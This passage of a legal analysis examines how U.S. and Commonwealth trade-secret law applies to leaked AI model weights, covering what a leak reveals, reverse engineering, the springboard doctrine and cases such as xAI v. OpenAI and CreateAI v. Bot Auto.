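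A theft is different because the owner never agreed to the disclosure. Melloy wrote that an owner can have made reasonable efforts to protect a secret even if a thief succeeds in taking it, and that trusting someone who later breaks a promise need not show otherwise. AvidAir argued that the instructions were freely available in the industry. Smith found that Revision 13 was not, and added that it wouldn't have mattered even if many companies had obtained it improperly. An owner that publishes part of its information can keep the rest secret, so the victim of a theft should be in at least as good a position.

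This reasoning protects the undisclosed parts better than it protects the leaked file. The copies of Revision 13 had a notice on them and passed between repair shops, whereas anyone with an internet connection could download Miqu. A developer's information may become generally known even if the developer took every reasonable precaution.

Theft can also leave an owner worse off than voluntary disclosure, because the owner doesn't choose what is disclosed. Rockwell gave customers drawings that showed how to install a press but not how to make its parts. OpenAI could likewise examine gpt-oss before release and decide what to reveal. A thief takes whatever is accessible, such as an unfinished checkpoint that reproduces private training text or the base model from which the developer makes all its products. The victim of a theft may have a stronger legal position than an owner who disclosed voluntarily,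 but outsiders may be able to learn more from the stolen file.

Miqu falls somewhere between the two, since Mistral had itself given copies to customers, but that need not have ended the model's secrecy. Rockwell gave its drawings to many machine shops, let them make copies and didn't insist on getting them back. Posner still thought a jury might find its precautions reasonable, because the shops had signed confidentiality agreements and needed the drawings to do Rockwell's work. If Mistral's early customers had made similar promises, its position would resemble Rockwell's. If "distributed quite openly" meant that they had made none, Mistral probably lost any claim to that model before the employee posted it. In either case, it could still have claimed as trade secrets the training data and methods it never handed over.

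With Gemini Nano, Google is closer to an ordinary software company because it sends the weights to users' devices as part of a product. Williams's footnote suggests that Google would therefore have trouble claiming the weights as a secret. Whether the methods it used to make the model are secret would be a separate question.

### Rulings on AI in 2026

No ruling in 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled how these rules apply to a leaked language model. The best-known recent candidate was xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through former employees. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit on June 15 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that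 xAI may not amend its complaint again. The case ended before the court considered how these rules apply, so it has little bearing on which parts of a model remain secret when others leak.

A Texas appeals court decided a more relevant case on September 15, about self-driving trucks. CreateAI's convolutional neural networks needed labeled road images for training, so the company had developed an elaborate labeling system. It sued Bot Auto, a company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) explains why the court refused to order Bot Auto to stop. Bot Auto used a single transformer that could learn from far less labeled data, so CreateAI's labeling methods were of little use to it. Both companies had "red" and "green" categories, but this did not show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much larger labeling system.

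CreateAI also claimed as a trade secret the arrangement of sensors on its trucks, which it had shown in a presentation to investors. The court compared these sensors to side-view mirrors, which anyone can see. The presentation exposed a design but not the work behind it, as a leaked configuration file would.

The case suggests that a company can keep a secret and still find it hard to enforce once competitors change technology. If a developer's old model leaks and its training depended on a special way of labeling data, a rival that trains a newer architecture without such labels could argue, as Bot Auto did, that it had no use for the method. The developer would have a better claim to a technique that still works after the architecture changes. DeepSeek's post-training algorithms, which it used for both V4 and V4.1-Flash, would be an example if DeepSeek had kept them secret.

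As Brown points out, the court did not rule that obsolete information automatically stops being a trade secret. It was reviewing the denial of a temporary order, on preliminary evidence, and it relied on other grounds too. It compared two companies' systems, not an old and a new version from the same developer. A court considering a leaked checkpoint and its successor would still have to start from cases like *AvidAir*.

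## When facts worked out from a leaked model stop being secret

Someone with the right method may be able to estimate a model's data mixture from the model file, even though the file doesn't show it directly. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is not a trade secret if competitors generally know it or if it is "readily ascertainable through proper means". A fact can therefore lose protection before any outsider works it out, if outsiders could do so easily enough and by proper means.

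### Software that anyone could translate

The clearest ruling on ease of discovery comes from a dispute over coin-counting machines. Arkeyo wrote software for Cummins Allison's machines and resold the machines with that software to Metro Bank in Britain. The two companies had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Arkeyo later sued Cummins for taking the software and asked the court to stop Cummins from selling machines directly to the bank. Cummins told the court that Arkeyo had posted the software on its own website. Arkeyo had announced this to Cummins by email in January 2016 and left the software there for fifteen months.

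The download was mostly executable code, which a free program called Dot Peek could turn back into source code that did everything Arkeyo's original did. Arkeyo had named ten functions as trade secrets, including charitable giving, the handling of British currency and a guessing game. Anyone could obtain all ten, either directly from the download or by running Dot Peek on it.

In *Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2017), Arkeyo argued that it had not published its source code. Judge Anita Brody compared converting the published software into source code to translating French into English. A secret posted in French is public even if English speakers need a translation.

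Arkeyo's other arguments failed too. No link led to the page, but its address ended in "new_software", which people could guess. Only three employees knew how to install the software, but the download included instructions. The nondisclosure agreements did not help, because people who had not signed one could download the file. Arkeyo had not used a password or encryption, and it had not obfuscated the code, which is a standard way to make decompiled code hard to read. Brody refused the order because Arkeyo was unlikely to prove that it had a trade secret.

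This was a preliminary ruling about an owner that published its own software, so it doesn't settle what happens after a theft. The court also applied an Illinois statute whose definition of a trade secret does not contain the words "readily ascertainable". The comparison with translation still helps to explain why Arkeyo lost when other software companies have won. Arkeyo's program was easy to decompile. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, explains that courts have let companies keep source code secret after distributing a program widely, because decompiling is usually difficult. The same position appears in the footnote in *Trandes*.

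### How much effort is too much

Reading an ordinary architecture from a model file is about as easy as decompiling Arkeyo's code, and the result is exact. Estimating the mix of data a model was trained on is much harder, and the estimate may be wrong. The best-tested method for estimating whole mixtures gave badly wrong shares for books and Wikipedia in one open model's training data.

Errors in an estimated data mixture are also harder to notice than errors in a decompiled program, because someone can run the program to see whether it works. A rival can check the mixture only by training models on it, which is the expense the rival hoped to avoid.

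Courts have no formula for deciding how much effort is too much. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Hrdy considers whether people can extract the information without much time, cost or effort. A workable test for a leaked model would add skill and accuracy. A fact would be readily ascertainable if a competent engineer with existing tools could work it out quickly, for much less than it would cost to discover independently, and accurately enough to rely on. No court has adopted this test, but it separates the cases fairly well:

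| Fact | Time and cost | Skill | Accuracy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkeyo's source code | Little, with a free tool | Little | Equivalent to the original | Not secret |
| Number and width of layers | Little | Basic | Exact | Readily ascertainable |
| Languages in the tokenizer's training text | Moderate | Specialist | Good, with suitable comparison texts | Probably readily ascertainable |
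| Full pretraining mixture | Moderate for an estimate, high to check it | Specialist | Rough for small categories | Details probably still secret |
| Training recipe | Extensive experiments | Expert team | Partial | Mostly still secret |

How much an estimate from a leaked model reveals depends on what competitors already knew. Suppose 12% of a developer's training data is mathematics, and competitors can already infer a range of 5% to 20% from published recipes. A method that returns the same range reveals nothing new, but one that returns 11% to 13% would spare a rival many of the experiments the developer ran.

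In 2005, an English judge took a view much less favorable to owners of secrets. EPI supplied Symphony with additives that made plastic degradable. The judge held that EPI's formula was public because anyone could find it by analyzing Symphony's finished plastic. Clarke (2009), in *Confidential information and trade secrets*, argues that the case was wrongly decided, partly because the judge did not consider how long an analysis would take, what it would cost or whether anyone had done one. Clarke would treat a secret in a product as public only if skilled people could see it on inspection, without any analysis or calculation.

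Clarke's criticism of the ruling is persuasive when applied to AI models. Any choice that affected the weights can in principle be analyzed, so a rule that ignored how difficult the analysis is would leave a developer with few secrets. But Clarke's own standard may protect too much. Multiplying out matrix sizes is a calculation, but it is so simple that an architecture found this way hardly seems secret.

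Clarke also warns that a solution tends to look obvious once seen. Researchers tested the mixture methods on models whose real mixtures they could look up. A courtroom demonstration on such models could make inference look easier than it is for an outsider who doesn't know the answer.

### Better tools and the date that counts

Any such test depends on the tools available. AI already lets people reverse-engineer products faster and with less information, according to the National Law Review. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) found no reported decision as of April 2026 on whether a secret becomes readily ascertainable when generative AI can reveal it. According to the article, courts will probably treat what an AI system discovers from public data like facts found in traditional public sources.

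*Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, predicts that the standard for secrecy will shift from what people can discover to what AI can discover, and that less information will qualify as a trade secret. Some commentators fear that most trade secrets would then disappear. The counterargument is that information AI can easily reconstruct from public sources never deserved protection.

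Leaked models are especially exposed to this change because copies stay in circulation, and the developer can't stop people from analyzing them with newer tools. GPT-6 Astra has already identified the training text of very small language models from their weights. If that ability extended to full-sized models, a training data mixture that was still secret when the model leaked could later become easy to recover.

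The date on which secrecy is judged therefore matters. The statute doesn't specify one, but its wording suggests the date of the alleged misuse. It defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using "a trade secret", so the information presumably has to be secret when the person does one of those things. For disclosure and use, the statute also refers to what the person knew "at the time".

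Suppose a model leaks in January, when nobody can work out its data mixture. In March, a rival bribes an engineer to reveal the mixture. In September, a researcher publishes a tool that can accurately work out mixtures from weights in an afternoon. The rival still took a trade secret in March, because the mixture was secret then. Another company that runs the tool on the leaked file in October has a much better defense, provided studying the file is a proper means of learning the mixture. By then, the mixture would be just as easy to ascertain if a later model also used it.

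Judging secrecy at the date of the leak would make the October company liable for using something any competitor could have found out by October. The leak date does matter in judging the developer's precautions, since nobody can guard against a tool that doesn't exist yet. The trial judge in *AvidAir* similarly judged each revision by the precautions in force when it came out.

### Taking AI products apart

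Section 1839(6)(B) excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from improper means. Someone who buys a machine may therefore dismantle it and use what they learn. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, has examined whether the same applies to AI products. When she asked a conference panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse-engineer ChatGPT, several panelists laughed. By early 2025, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's outputs to develop a competing model.

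Hrdy begins by identifying the secret, which could be an algorithm, code, training data or the way a developer trained and tuned the model. A court would then consider how hard the information is to extract and whether the extraction method was improper. It might compare clever prompting to dismantling a purchased product, or to hacking a computer. Hrdy doubts that standard terms of use put ordinary users under a duty of confidentiality, but notes that some courts have treated knowingly breaking such terms as improper in itself.

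OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical looked like the first real test. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot that gives the public two questions a week and licensed professionals unlimited access. In February 2025 it accused Pathway of using someone else's professional identification number to get in, then writing prompts to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* reported that lawyers saw problems with the trade-secret claim from the start because reverse engineering is legal.

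No court reached the question. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue those allegations against Doximity instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The Doximity defendants argued that a system prompt was not secret if anyone could ask the chatbot for it. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction* reports that OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims. Its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. A developer whose model leaks can't rely on contracts in the same way, because a stranger who downloads the file hasn't agreed to one.

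The most useful decision so far is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (Eleventh Circuit, 2020). Compulife had a secret database of life-insurance rates and let anyone get individual quotes from it on a public website. Its competitors hired a hacker, who used a bot to collect millions of quotes. A magistrate judge found no misappropriation because each quote was public. The appeals court disagreed, because taking enough quotes could amount to taking the database.

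The appeals court added that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more data than any person could. It drew on a case in which photographers flew over DuPont's methanol plant and took pictures that threatened to reveal a secret process. The court in that case called the photography improper even though the photographers broke no aviation rule and DuPont had left the plant open to view from above.

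In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a finding that Compulife's competitors had misappropriated its database by using a bot to take between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The court stressed that automated collection may be legitimate, but that these competitors had deceptively copied Compulife's code to make the bot work.

*Compulife* applies more closely to someone who sends a closed model millions of queries than to someone who studies a leaked file, because the file's holder never contacts the developer's servers. But the court's reasoning about small pieces could help a developer if a rival inferred one minor fact after another from the weights until it had a substantial part of the secret recipe. The case is a limited guide because Compulife's competitors never argued that they had reverse-engineered anything, and the court left that question open.

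In the *Written Description* post, Hrdy mentions an experiment with Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* recommends that legislators state that using AI to obtain a secret is not improper in itself.

### Studying a stolen file

Arkeyo published its software, and OpenEvidence and Compulife ran services the public could use. By contrast, a leaked model may reach the people who study it because someone stole it or broke a promise.

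The developer would argue that reverse engineering is lawful only if the person got the product lawfully. The statute's phrase "any other lawful means" suggests that it refers to lawful reverse engineering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses*, an archived guide for prosecutors, quotes a 1996 statement from the Congressional Record that reverse engineering should be fine for someone who has "lawfully gained access" to a secret. It also cites a ruling that someone who used improper means can't escape liability by showing that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret.

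If this argument is right, even an easy inference may not help a rival. Suppose an unusual architecture can be learned only by opening a stolen file. Software may print it in seconds, but nobody can ascertain it through *proper* means. The architecture would lose protection only by becoming generally known, a test that doesn't depend on how people learned it.

A rival would answer that the file is now public and that people who studied it later did nothing wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, as quoted in *Reverse Engineering*, permits analysis of "publicly available products or information", and the quoted passage sets no condition on how the product became available. Someone who downloads Miqu from a public website today hasn't bribed anyone or broken a promise.

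The rival could also point to the statute's wording, under which a person can be liable for using knowledge that came "from or through" someone who acquired the trade secret improperly. The employee who leaked Miqu took a file of weights and probably never knew the data mixture, so a rival could argue that the employee never had that secret to pass on.

The DuPont case weakens that argument. The photographers didn't have to understand how to make methanol, because an expert could work out the process from their pictures. A court could see a leaked model as a similar record of how the developer made it. But DuPont sued the people who took the pictures, whereas someone who studies a leaked model may be a stranger who found it on a public website years later.

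Much would depend on what the person studying the file knew. Someone who downloaded Miqu in its first few days could only guess where it came from. After Mensch's statement on January 31, a company that followed AI news would have trouble claiming ignorance.

In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler considers a startup that innocently builds on a public model distilled without authorization, which raises a problem similar to building on a leaked model. The rules on innocent recipients assume that secrets pass between identifiable people or companies, and Tishler finds it unclear how they apply to weights on Hugging Face. Courts in England and Australia can restrain an innocent recipient once the owner gives notice, though Clarke describes this as controversial, especially when the recipient paid in good faith.

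The developer's case is probably strongest against a rival that studies the file soon after a well-publicized leak and works out something nobody else knows. The case weakens as copies spread. Researchers have used Miqu in published work, and a court might be reluctant to treat every new user as a wrongdoer.

### When someone publishes the answer

A researcher who works out a secret data mixture from a leaked model and posts it online may be liable for disclosing it. But the post could still end the secret for everyone else once competitors generally know the mixture.

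Clarke suggests that a document on the internet makes a secret public if enough people with the relevant skills have read it or are likely to. A paper read by the main AI laboratories would meet this test, but a forum comment that was ignored might not.

It may also matter whether anyone has confirmed the information. In one Australian case, unknown people had already posted online the names of three football players who had tested positive for illicit drugs. The judge treated the posts as rumor or speculation and barred a newspaper from publishing the names. An estimated data mixture is also partly speculation until someone confirms it. A developer that publicly corrected the estimate would provide that confirmation, so it may be wiser to say nothing.

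Clarke thought a person who broke a confidence by publishing a secret should not be able to use the publication as a complete defense. An order to stop using the secret might be pointless after publication, but the court could award damages instead. The courts had not clearly decided this point when Clarke wrote.

### The springboard doctrine

English courts have also developed a remedy for information that is partly public. Under the springboard doctrine, a person who received information in confidence may not use it to get a head start over people who must work from public sources.

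In an early case, from 1948, the defendants could have bought a leather punch in a shop and paid a draftsman to produce the drawings needed to make it. To save that work, they used the owner's confidential drawings, or tools made from them, and the court held that this was a breach of confidence. In a later case, *Terrapin*, the judge said that confidential information stays a springboard "even when all the features have been published", because competitors who took the product apart would still have to prepare plans, run tests and probably build a prototype.

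The doctrine suits cases where a leak reveals only part of what an insider knows. Suppose a developer gives a customer's engineer its exact data mixture in confidence, and outsiders later estimate the rough proportions from a leaked model. If the engineer then uses the exact figures for a competitor, the competitor skips tests that everyone else still has to run. An English court could restrain that use even though part of the information is public.

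The restraint should last only as long as the unfair advantage, and Clarke gives two ways to measure that advantage's length. A court can estimate how long the defendant would have needed to reach the same result from public information alone, or how long a skilled outsider would need to reverse-engineer the product once it was available. If the competitor would have needed ten months of its own experiments, but a skilled outsider could extract the mixture from the leaked file in four, the restraint would last ten months under the first measure and four under the second. Better inference tools would shorten the second period.

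The doctrine is less useful against strangers. Someone who finds a leaked model online received nothing from the developer in confidence, so the developer would first have to show that the person knew about the breach or had since learned of it.

A developer that wins its claim may still gain little. In *Polwood v. Foxworth*, an Australian dispute over a machine for making potting mix, a company had used confidential information after its license expired. The trial judge refused to extend a temporary ban because the ban had already removed the company's head start. The appeals court also refused to give the owner of the information the full benefit of the resulting invention, because the company had contributed work of its own. By the same reasoning, a developer could not expect to own a rival's entire model just because the rival had used one secret fact to build it.

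## What a developer must prove to claim secrecy over later models

A developer whose old model has leaked can still sue a rival to protect its newer models and training methods. To win, the developer must describe each secret precisely, show that outsiders couldn't easily get it from the leaked file and that it still has value, and prove that the rival misused it.

### Describing the secret

Trandes lost its claim to its engineering formulas because it wouldn't say what they were, and companies still lose this way. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review*, a law firm's survey of 2025 decisions, reports that courts kept rejecting claims to vague categories such as "databases". Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) cites *T2 Modus v. Williams-Arowolo*, in which a federal court in Texas ruled in 2023 that the plaintiff had not identified its AI-related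 secrets well enough. In *APT v. MarketDial*, the Federal Circuit applied Utah law, which doesn't demand pinpoint precision. According to Mondaq, APT still lost because its description was too unclear for a court to judge whether the information was secret or valuable.

A 2025 case about a metals distributor, Double Eagle, is closer to a partial leak, because some of what the company claimed as secret was already public. One of its sales managers downloaded 2,660 files before leaving for a competitor. The claimed secrets included specifications for alloys used in pump shafts, but Double Eagle had posted parts of one specification on its website, and its customers had similar specifications. Greenberg Traurig notes that Double Eagle lost in the Tenth Circuit partly because it had not separated any secret portions from the rest. After a leak, a developer has to separate the parts of its recipe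 that are still secret from those people can read from the leaked file.

A claim to "our proprietary data mixture and training methodology" would therefore probably fail. The developer would do better to claim, for example, that it raises mathematics from 8% to 20% of the data for the last tenth of pretraining, when the model's score on a particular internal test levels off. An expert could compare that description with published recipes and the leaked file. Federal law lets the developer file such details under seal, so it can sue without making them public.

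The weights of an unreleased successor are easier to describe, because the developer can give the court the file without explaining what each number does. It would have more trouble claiming the way the model works as a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm, quotes the scholar John Villasenor's warning that a plaintiff can't admit to being unsure how its algorithm works and then say that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret".

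The law a developer sues under partly determines when it must describe its secrets. California requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence about them from the defendant. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the federal statute has no such rule. While the two sides were still exchanging evidence, the trial judge had struck out most of the secrets claimed by Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision because courts should usually wait until summary judgment or trial to decide whether a description is precise enough, which is a question of fact.

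After a leak, a developer may suspect that a rival has its methods without knowing which ones. Under *Quintara*, the developer can see some of the rival's records before it has to finalize its list of claimed secrets. The rival will object that this lets the developer write the list to match whatever it finds, which California's rule exists largely to prevent. Even in federal court, the developer's first complaint needs enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss.

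### Proving that the leak did not reveal it

A developer's claim may also depend on who has to prove whether outsiders could easily have worked out the secret. Comet Technologies won $40 million from XP Power in a trade-secret trial in which the judge told the jury that XP had to prove Comet's secrets were lawfully discoverable. In 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

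Under the federal statute, information is a trade secret only if competitors can't readily ascertain it, so the owner has to prove that they can't. California omits this requirement from its definition and treats ease of discovery as a defense that the defendant has to prove. A developer suing over a leak therefore has a harder task under federal law, because it has to prove a negative. Toren (2026) warns lawyers not to overlook this difference in *Reverse Engineering, ‘Readily Ascertainable’, and the Burden of Proof*.

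The developer's one advantage is that it knows the real data mixture. It could give an outside expert the leaked file and the best public tools, but not the mixture, and compare the expert's estimate with the truth. If the estimate was as poor as LLMSurgeon's was for the share of books in OLMo-3's data, a jury could reasonably conclude that the file doesn't reveal the mixture. Withholding the mixture from the expert would also meet Clarke's concern that solutions look obvious in hindsight. But the rival would probably bring its own expert with better tools.

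A developer can't prove secrecy just by showing that nobody had yet analyzed the leaked model. In *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas* (2025), one sensor maker had used designs that another had shared with it in confidence during merger talks. The owner then began selling a product containing the secret in February 2005, and the defendant took that product apart in January 2006. The Federal Circuit, applying Texas law, held that the secret had become accessible when the product went on sale, because an engineer could have reverse-engineered it in about a week. For a leaked model, the equivalent date might be when a good enough analysis tool first became available, even if nobody ran it until a year later.

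The court used that date to calculate damages. It upheld a finding that the defendant's head start lasted 26 months, which would put its end in April 2007. A large customer had approved the defendant as a supplier in September 2006, and the court let the owner claim profits from all sales that depended on that approval, including those made after the head start ended. A rival that used a stolen training recipe to win an important customer could owe profits on sales it made even after honest competitors would have caught up.

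### Whether a replaced model's secrets still have value

A secret about an old model may also lose its value when the developer replaces the model. Hrdy and Lemley argue in *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (2021) that a company can lose a trade secret this way even if nobody discloses it.

Their argument starts from the statute's requirement that the owner get economic value from keeping the information secret. They read this to mean that the owner must be getting that value at the time of the alleged misappropriation, and that usefulness to somebody else is not enough. They imagine Microsoft keeping the source code of its first word processor secret while it releases new versions, up to Word 47.3. At some point, publishing the original code would no longer harm Microsoft's business, and the code would stop being a trade secret.

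Hrdy and Lemley would borrow a rule from trademark law, which requires a company that has stopped using a trademark to prove that it intends to resume use in the reasonably foreseeable future. The owner of an unused trade secret would have to prove the same intent or show that the secret still gave it some other competitive advantage. It could not wait until someone else made money from the information and then claim to have seen its value all along. They think the present statute already supports this approach. But they found that courts routinely accept weak evidence of value from owners, so a developer would probably face an easier test today than the one they propose.

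Hrdy and Lemley cite one ruling that supports the opposite view. In *Dow Corning v. Xiao* (2012), a federal court in Michigan gave the example of the iPhone 4, whose secrets did not become worthless when Apple released the 4S. New products, including AI models, often reuse much of their predecessors' engineering. DeepSeek, for example, reused post-training algorithms, and OpenAI reused data filters. If either company had kept its method secret and retired the older model, publishing the method would still have helped competitors catch up with the newer one. The method would pass Hrdy and Lemley's own test, because the developer would still be using it to compete.

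Hrdy and Lemley's argument is stronger against a claim of secrecy over the exact weights of a retired model, or over a training method that the successor no longer uses. The developer could answer that a free copy of the old model would take customers from its cheapest current one. Hrdy and Lemley accept that a company gets value from shelving a product that would compete with its others. They also recognize that knowing what doesn't work can be valuable, which would help a developer that dropped a method because it failed at larger scale. The developer would have little basis left for claiming secrecy over a model so outdated that nobody would choose it even for free.

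If a court agreed that a developer had abandoned a secret, former employees who knew it would be free under trade-secret law to publish it or use it elsewhere, though the developer might still sue them for breach of contract.

### A secret that the rival has no use for

*CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, the Texas case about self-driving trucks, involved a company that had left the market and technology that had since advanced. CreateAI, formerly called TuSimple, dismantled its trucking program in the summer of 2023, according to Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025). It later turned to AI-powered entertainment.

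The court's reasoning about CreateAI's labeling methods, however, depended on whether they were useful for Bot Auto's transformer. Brown recounts that CreateAI's former chief executive, by then at Bot Auto, testified that material about CreateAI's older convolutional networks was "intrinsically incompatible" with the new system. The witness had an obvious interest in saying so. But the appeals court was reviewing the denial of a temporary injunction, so it had to decide only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion.

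The ruling therefore sets no general rule about obsolete secrets. It also rested on other grounds, and 600 Commerce, a blog about Texas appeals, quotes several of them. The court said that redundancy in safety technology, meaning backup systems, "is not a trade secret" in itself. It added that even if the two companies had identical steering requirements, these would describe the standard a product has to meet rather than how to meet it. A developer would face the same objection if it claimed secrecy for the requirement that its next model handle a million tokens at once, though its method of achieving this could still qualify as a trade secret.

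The court also doubted that CreateAI would suffer harm that a reasonable royalty could not compensate. Bot Auto had argued that money would be an adequate remedy because CreateAI was trying to license its alleged secrets. Hrdy and Lemley regard licensing as a way for owners to get value from secrets they no longer use. A developer that licenses its old methods may therefore find it easier to prove that they are still trade secrets, but harder to get an order that stops a rival from using them.

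### What xAI could not show about OpenAI

A developer must also connect the secret to the company it is suing. Elon Musk's xAI has twice failed to do this in its case against OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026, because almost all of its allegations concerned the employees' conduct rather than OpenAI's. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not misappropriation. In some states, an owner can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California rejects this argument, and adds that xAI had weakened its case by winning an early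 order that barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its files were gone. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, so xAI could hardly argue that Li had used the files there.

xAI next asked for six months to gather more evidence. Lin refused, reasoning that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

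xAI's next complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given to OpenAI engineers while applying for the job. xAI said that Li's slides contained details of its "training recipes and checkpoints", as well as which methods had worked best and what had gone wrong in training. This is the kind of information that usually stays inside a company when only an old model leaks.

Lin dismissed this complaint too, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on June 15. Lin found that even if Li had revealed trade secrets, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew or should have known it. xAI had not given the court the slides, so the court could not tell how detailed they were, and xAI had not alleged that Li displayed them. The first slide was marked "confidential", but the interviewers might have thought this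 referred to Li's agreement to keep the recruitment secret. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the document carried the name of its owner, Genentech, and the words "Internal Only".

Lin's second reason was that a company "acquires" a secret under the federal statute only through active conduct, not by passively hearing it. A rival that searched for a leaked model and downloaded it would probably meet that test, but one whose new engineer mentioned the training recipe in a meeting might not, unless it went on to use the recipe. The ruling therefore makes the undisclosed recipe harder to protect in one respect than the leaked file, because employees can remember a recipe and repeat it in conversation.

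The Ninth Circuit may yet disagree with Lin. xAI filed a notice of appeal on July 13, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal expenses, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports.

Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, has been more willing to infer use at this early stage. In a 2025 case about insurance pricing software, it asked what anyone would do with such software "except 'use' it". The defendants in that case were company insiders who had allegedly started a competing insurer with the software, so use was easier to infer than it would have been in xAI's case.

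### Proving that the rival used the undisclosed recipe

If a rival releases a much better model six months after a leak, the rival may have built on the leaked file, done its own research, or obtained the developer's unpublished training recipe. If the leaked file counts as public, the developer can claim secrecy only over the recipe and must show that the rival's success came from it.

*Coda v. Goodyear*, a dispute over self-inflating tires, shows how a plaintiff can fail at this step. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Coda had already disclosed some of its claimed secrets in a 2007 patent application and a 2008 magazine article. Coda also could not prove that Goodyear had used the secrets at issue rather than developing its technology independently. A developer whose model has leaked faces both problems, because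 the leaked file has already disclosed part of its work and competent rivals are doing similar research.

Courts accept indirect evidence. In one software case that Beck Reed Riden describes, the defendant's product had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which copying would explain. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused former executives of taking its source code to a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after one of the executives left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed these independently so fast. The competitor had also put its radar at the front center of the roof, where WeRide's code needed it, while most companies put theirs elsewhere. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

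A leak makes a rival's fast progress weaker evidence that it took the training recipe, because there is now another explanation, possibly an innocent one. Fine-tuning the leaked model or training another model on its answers can produce quick gains without the recipe. Independent work can also be quick, as the DAPO team showed.

The test that traced Miqu to Llama 2 could even make the developer's claim about the recipe harder to prove. If it showed that the rival's model descended from the leaked one, the rival could attribute its model's abilities to the leaked model. The developer might still have a separate claim about the leaked file.

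The rival's internal records would be much better evidence. Two capable teams rarely choose the same value for every setting. The DAPO team and DeepSeek, for example, chose very different upper limits on changes in a token's probability. A match on standard values would not be evidence of copying, but a court could reasonably infer copying if the rival's configuration file matched the developer's on several unusual values and the rival's logs contained no experiments to explain them.

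Messages between employees can be just as persuasive. In *Harbor Business Compliance v. Firstbase.io* (2025), a Firstbase employee boasted of persuading Harbor, the company's business partner, to share filing deadlines so that Firstbase could build its own reminder system. Firstbase soon launched its own service nationwide. Greenberg Traurig reports that the Third Circuit considered the messages, the fast launch and similarities between the products together enough to prove use.

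But a developer usually gets such records only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Before that, it has to rely on the rival's products, papers and patent applications. Beck Reed Riden advises plaintiffs to hire technical experts before suing and to immediately demand that the defendant preserve its engineering records.

### A worked example

Suppose a thief posts a 4-bit copy of last year's model online, and so many people download it that a court would treat the file as public. The developer has since released a successor as a paid service. It trained the successor from new random weights, using the same tokenizer and nearly the same data mixture, but with a new kind of attention and an improved version of the old post-training method.

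| Information | Visible in the leaked file? | Inferable from it? | Reused in the successor? | Still claimable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, nearly all of it | The few remaining settings, by trial and error | Yes, except the attention | Only the new attention design |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Roughly which languages were in its training text | Yes, unchanged | No |
| Old weights | Approximately | Not the lost digits | No | The exact values, if the developer can show they have extra value |
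| Data mixture | No | Rough shares of the largest categories | Yes, nearly unchanged | Exact shares and changes during training, but probably not the rough shares |
| Post-training method | No | Very little, though rivals can imitate its effects | Yes, in improved form | Yes |
| Successor weights | No | No | They are the successor | Yes |

The developer loses secrecy over the tokenizer in both models because they share it, even though none of the successor's files leaked. Reusing the post-training method, however, helps the developer prove that the method still has value, since the leaked file doesn't reveal it. If the developer had dropped the method, a rival could cite Hrdy and Lemley to argue that the developer had abandoned it.

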